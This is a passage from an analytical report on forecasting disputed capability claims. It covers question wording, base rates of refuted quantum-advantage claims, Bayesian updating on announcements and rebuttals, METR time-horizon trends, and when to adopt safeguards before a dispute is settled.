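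The question writer has to decide whether a later refutation reverses the answer. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. The judge counts any refutation published during it and then settles the question for good. Ruling on the day of the announcement would let many weak claims count, while always allowing reversals would mean no score was ever final. Six months would have been enough to catch the refutations of IBM's magnet simulation, BlueQubit's peaked circuits and the broad reading of Microsoft's translation claim, but not the refutation of Sycamore's claim. A longer wait catches more errors but delays the feedback that forecasters learn from.

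Some results will be mixed, such as D-Wave's, where critics reproduced only part of the work. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling such questions at a probability, such as 75%, instead of cancelling them. This preserves some information, but forecasters have to guess which number the judge will choose.

### One question written twice

"Will AI be better than superforecasters by the end of 2027?" is a bad question because someone could answer yes today by citing one ranking and no by citing another.

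A better version is: "In a contest of at least 300 questions between January and June 2027, will a single AI system have a lower average squared error than the median forecast of at least 20 superforecasters?" It still needs further conditions.

| Condition | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both sides forecast the same questions on the same days, before anyone knows the answers | Whether forecasts from 2024 are a fair baseline, or the AI saw leaked answers |
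| No question has a public market price | Whether the AI is only copying the market |
| The organisers name the system before the start, and nobody edits its forecasts | Whether someone picked the luckiest of many entries, or a person helped |
| The 95% interval for the AI's lead excludes zero | Whether "statistically indistinguishable" counts as a win |
| The Forecasting Research Institute is the judge, with three named statisticians as a substitute | Whose analysis decides |
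| The judge considers errors reported by June 30, 2028, and the answer is final after that | Whether a discovery in 2030 reverses the result |
| If nobody holds such a contest, the question is void | Whether an untested ability means no |

Three further questions cover what the contest leaves out. Will any company announce by the end of 2027 that its AI forecasts better than superforecasters? If so, will the same statisticians judge the first such claim to be still unrefuted a year later? By the end of 2028, will Good Judgment be selling forecasts made by AI alone? The answers could easily differ, as the Center for AI Safety's 2024 announcement showed.

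### What precision costs

A narrowly worded question can miss what people care about. A system could win this contest on hundreds of routine questions and still give poor advice about a war. Removing questions with market prices prevents systems from copying those prices, but it may also remove the subjects that matter most.

Metaculus recommends questions about well-defined facts and suggests replacing "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's future score in a report on political freedom. The new question is much easier to settle, but a country can lose freedom without collapsing. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that each added detail makes it more likely that the criteria won't match the headline. This can mislead the many readers who see only the headline and the percentage.

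Splitting one question into four also divides the forecasters' attention. About 1,800 people have forecast on Metaculus' question about weakly general AI, but only five on its narrow question about the Loebner silver medal. An author with few forecasters may do better to drop the question about the announcement and ask only about the result and whether it holds up.

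## How far to revise a forecast when a claim is disputed

Even when a question is well worded, forecasters still have to decide how much to believe a claim while experts dispute it. They can start from the base rate, the share of similar past claims that were overturned.

### How often quantum claims have fallen

Quantum advantage has the best record for counting how often capability claims are overturned. LaRose lists eleven claims, of which D-Wave's is now counted as challenged, and seven prominent later ones bring the total to eighteen. The share that has been overturned depends heavily on how "overturned" is defined.

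| What counts as falling | LaRose's eleven | All eighteen |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 2 (18%) | 4 (22%) |
| Refuted or weakly refuted | 6 (55%) | 9 (50%) |
| Challenged or worse | 9 (82%) | 12 (67%) |

The middle figure for all the claims drops from 50% to 40% if the four photonic experiments, which a single paper weakly refuted, count as one contest.

The newest claims look safer than they are, because critics have had less time to challenge them. Qedma's and Algorithmiq's results were only four months old in early December 2026, and four of the nine claims that received a weak refutation or worse had stood for about a year or more first. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They compare each death only with the patients who had survived as long, and the same method works for claims.

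Five of the eighteen claims were weakly refuted or worse within about four months, so 72% survived that period. The same then happened to one of the eleven claims that had lasted a year, one of nine at 23 months, one of seven at 24 months, and one of six at 30 months. Multiplying the survival rates gives 0.72 × 10/11 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6, or about 42%. A new claim of this kind therefore has perhaps a 58% chance of a weak refutation or worse within about two and a half years, compared with 50% in the simple count. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

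Critics may also be getting faster. Three of the seven later claims were overturned within four months, compared with two of LaRose's eleven. One likely reason is that critics reuse each other's work. LaRose traces how one line of ideas developed from the first challenges to Sycamore's claim to its final refutation, and anyone challenging a similar claim today can start with the ideas that refuted it.

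### Do the figures apply to AI?

AI claims resemble quantum ones in some ways. Companies announce both, often after comparing their machine with a rival method that they had little reason to improve. A single unexpected success can also overturn a claim that no other model can do something, or that a particular model can't. Past AI claims give reason for caution too. About 30% of the seemingly new solutions on Tao's list turned out to have earlier counterparts, and the broad versions of Microsoft's translation claim and GPT-4's bar exam claim did not hold up.

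A fair comparison between a machine and a group of people should last longer than a quantum advantage, because classical programs keep improving and people mostly do not. AI progress also tends to help the claimant, since the next model may do what this one could not. But a false AI claim may go unrefuted for longer, because AI developers often keep their models and test data private, whereas Google published Sycamore's circuits and samples.

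For AI claims that rule out every rival or every possible attempt, it seems reasonable to start with a chance of being overturned near 50%. The quantum record seems a much weaker guide to other claims. A proof that several independent programs have checked has almost no chance of being overturned, but the claim that nobody had proved the result before has a substantial chance.

### An announcement, then a rebuttal

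This example uses invented numbers to show the method. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system has crossed a threshold, and then its developer announces that it has. The forecaster believes that a developer would announce a crossing 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not.

In 1,000 such cases, 300 systems have crossed the threshold, and developers announce 240 of those crossings. The other 700 have not crossed it, but developers announce crossings for 140 of them. So 240 of the 380 announcements are true, and the forecast should rise from 30% to 63%.

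Skilled critics then try to refute the claim. The forecaster thinks a true claim would survive 90% of the time and a false one 40% of the time.

| What happens | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer announces a crossing | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| The claim survives serious attempts to refute it | 216 | 56 | 79% |
| Critics publish a strong rebuttal | 24 | 84 | 22% |

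After the rebuttal, the forecast is lower than the original 30%, because the rebuttal is stronger evidence against the claim than the announcement was for it. The rebuttal is six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, while the announcement was only four times as likely if the system had crossed the threshold as if it had not.

Until the critics finish, the forecaster should expect the claim to survive 72% of the time (272 of 380). Once they finish, that forecast will probably rise by 16 points, but it may fall by 41. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so the possibility of a rebuttal is not by itself a reason to lower the forecast again.

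Base rates can help forecasters choose these numbers. In this example, 37% of announcements are false. A forecaster who expects half of them to be false should treat an announcement as only about 2.3 times more likely after a real crossing than without one, which would raise the 30% to 50% instead of 63%.

A rebuttal can justify a large revision without refuting the whole claim. In May 2020, the group that estimated 12 hours for Sycamore's full task also ran an easier version with 14 cycles instead of 20. LaRose reports that the group produced three million samples in 264 seconds, about twice as fast as Sycamore, although Google had estimated 1.1 years. This result was better evidence than the 12-hour estimate because the group had actually run the task, and it came almost 18 months before anyone completed the full version. However, several rebuttals that rely on the same method deserve little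 more weight than one, because a flaw in the method would affect them all.

### When silence counts

The lack of a rebuttal may only mean that nobody tried to refute the claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that able critics have worked on the claim in the example. If they haven't, it is equally likely to go unrefuted whether it is true or false. Overall, a true claim goes unrefuted 99% of the time and a false one 94% of the time, so the lack of a rebuttal raises the forecast only from 63% to 64%.

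The response to IBM's 2023 magnet simulation is an example of a serious test. Schirber reports in *A Moving Target for Quantum Advantage* that Joseph Tindall's group at the Flatiron Institute noticed that IBM's partners had used tensor networks with a different layout from the chip. With a matching layout, the group got more accurate results than the quantum computer, and Tindall said that some of the runs would fit on a mobile phone. IBM's Abhinav Kandala called this "exactly the kind of response we were hoping for". If specialists like these had tried for a year and failed, that would have been good evidence for IBM's claim.

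Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up its research, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR adds that even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The lack of a public refutation is therefore almost no evidence about whether the claims are right.

A claim can still be overturned after skilled researchers have tried and failed to overturn it. Manabe and colleagues judged IBM and Chicago's 64-qubit circuit to be beyond their methods, but another group simulated it three months later.

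### Can forecasters tell which findings will fail?

Researchers in psychology and economics have tested whether experts can predict which published findings will hold up. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which teams repeated a total of 103 studies, typically with more participants. Before the results came out, other researchers traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing otherwise. They also gave their own probabilities in a survey.

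If a price or average survey answer of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%.

| Field | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first project | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, second project | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |

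Accuracy figures like these can be misleading without a base rate. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) points out that replications in social psychology had succeeded only 25% of the time, so anyone who always bet on failure would have been right 75% of the time. In the pooled data, that strategy would have been right only about half the time, so the markets did contain information. But in economics, they did no better than predicting that every finding would replicate.

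Traders were also too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. A forecaster who had seen this pattern before could have improved on the markets by forecasting a lower rate than the average price implied. The traders also knew that a replication was coming, how the team would run it and what would count as success, and people forecasting AI disputes rarely have these advantages.

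The markets on LK-99 did worse. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that this material was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure, meaning that it conducted electricity without resistance. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the probability of confirmation reached the 40s or 50s on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi, and was similar on Manifold, which uses play money. By late August, prices had fallen to between 5% and 10%. On the Metaculus question *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), the 492 forecasters finished at 0.1%, and the question resolved no.

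One failure does not prove that 40% was a bad forecast, since events with a 40% chance fail more often than they happen. *Mantic Monday* gives better evidence that it was. The physicists its author most respected had been very sceptical throughout, and on Manifold the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with excellent forecasting records, while the largest bets in favour came from people without such records. The author concludes that prices followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. Having many traders did not prevent this. The main market had more than 5,000 by August 29, according to Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor*.

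The arithmetic of the earlier example also suggests that prices were too high. If a forecaster had given the material a 1% chance before the announcement, and the announcement was four times as likely with a real discovery as without one, that chance would have risen to only 4%. Justifying a price of 45% would have required evidence about 80 times as likely if LK-99 worked as if it didn't, and the first preprints were much weaker than that.

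In the replication studies, market prices and average survey answers were closely correlated (0.84). A planner with no market to consult should therefore be able to get much of the same information by asking a dozen independent specialists for a probability.

### How far a date slips

A dispute is often about a single result, while a long-range forecast depends on a trend. If a developer overstated what its model can do, models in general may still be improving as fast as before. They then cross the threshold later than claimed, and a simple formula gives the delay.

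If ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> in *t* months. A claim that overstated ability by a factor of *k* leaves a gap that growth has to close, so the delay is the *t* for which 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> = *k*:

*t* = *D* × log₂ *k*

The formula needs a measure of ability that has a unit, such as METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes successfully 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of about seven months in the original data for 2019 to 2025.

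| Overstated by a factor of | Delay if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |

For example, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current rate, they would reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in about nine months. Even if the real figure today were only half as high, which would be a serious error in the claim, that date would move back by less than four months.

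There is some evidence that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and bring threshold crossings forward by one or two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend itself.

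Forecasters can also revise too little. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with five for the previous leader, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% interval for METR's new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At today's rate of progress, it would take 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top, so the measurement was a good reason to expect faster progress but too imprecise to support an exact date.

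### When the formula fails

The delay is longer if growth slows. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months just after the claim, a tenfold overstatement would mean a delay of two years instead of one.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work is much slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam compared time horizons at an 80% success rate, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about a year and a half behind the extrapolations. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If it doubled only once a year, closing the same gap would take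 five years. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, and Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. Still, a forecaster should use a doubling time from the kind of work the question is about.

The formula also fails when a test is saturated, because nobody can say how large *k* is. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are the main difficulty. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but they warn in the full title of their report that abilities "are getting harder to measure". A forecaster should therefore widen the range of possible dates as models approach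 the top of a test, even if the line on the chart still looks straight.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The formula should therefore work better for today's models than for those of a few years ago, if the pattern continues for much longer tasks.

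A doubling time doesn't help revise a forecast if the test behind the claim measured a different ability from the one that matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way. If a developer claimed that its model could replace researchers because it wrote excellent code, further doublings on coding tasks would not show when it will choose good research questions.

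A dispute about the speed of progress can move a forecast date much further than a dispute about one model's capability level. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts of when an AI system would be so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They did so after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance that such a system would exist before 2029. After the revision, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

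METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. A threshold 36 months away at the historical rate would be 28 months away at 1.3 times that rate, 18 months at twice and 12 months at three times. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to bring their dates forward, but this one disputed estimate still leaves a range of 16 months, even assuming the pace lasts.

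### Acting before the dispute is settled

A planner should first ask whether the result of the dispute would change the decision. In the earlier example, the probability of a crossing is 63% after the announcement and will be either 79% or 22% once the dispute is settled. If missing a crossing would be 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the cut-off for acting is about 5%. Both possible results are above that, so the planner should add the safeguards without waiting for the dispute to end.

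If missing a crossing would be only twice as bad as adding needless safeguards, the cut-off is 33%, and a strong rebuttal would change the decision. Even so, waiting is worthwhile only if little harm would occur in the meantime. Let the loss from needless safeguards be 1 and the loss from a missed crossing be 2. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.37, because there is a 37% chance that the safeguards are needless. Learning the result first would cut this to 0.27 if no harm happened during the wait. That reduction disappears if more than about 8% of the possible harm would occur while the planner waits.

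A disputed claim can also come true before the dispute is settled. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, a claim that overstated ability tenfold would come true within a year. Sycamore's critics took two years to produce a weak refutation and more than four and a half to produce a full one. An organisation that waits for a final verdict may therefore get it after a later model has crossed the threshold.

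It helps to separate the steps that take longest from those that are hardest to undo. A hospital worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, could start replacing old software as soon as a credible company announces a dangerous capability, because the work takes months and is useful even if the claim is wrong. It could wait for independent tests before disconnecting systems that doctors rely on, and decide in advance which test results would justify doing so.

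### False precision

A figure like 63% is less precise than it looks because it comes from guesses. In the example, a forecaster might reasonably have started anywhere from 20% to 40%, and judged the announcement to be two to eight times as likely if the threshold had been crossed as if it had not. The forecast would then be between 33% and 84% after the announcement, and between 8% and 47% after the strong rebuttal.

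Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale like Celsius, on which each additional unit means the same increase. If so, "the claim overstated the model's ability by a factor of two" has no clear meaning unless it refers to a particular measure, such as task length. If forecasters use that measure to calculate how far to push back a date, the delay may not apply to the ability that people care about.

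These are good reasons to round the numbers and give ranges, but not to stop using them. A planner who doesn't give a probability still has to act or wait, and either choice implies a view about whether the probability is above the cut-off. Explicit numbers also help people find where they disagree. Two forecasters at 30% and 80% may find they agree about the rebuttal and differ only on how often this company's announcements are true, which they can check against its record.

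Rounding rarely changes the decision. With a cut-off of 5%, every figure in both ranges leads to the same action. With a cut-off of 33%, every figure in the range after the announcement justifies acting, but the range after the rebuttal includes figures above and below the cut-off. The planner should then spend time checking the rebuttal, starting with whether the critics tested the same model on the same task.
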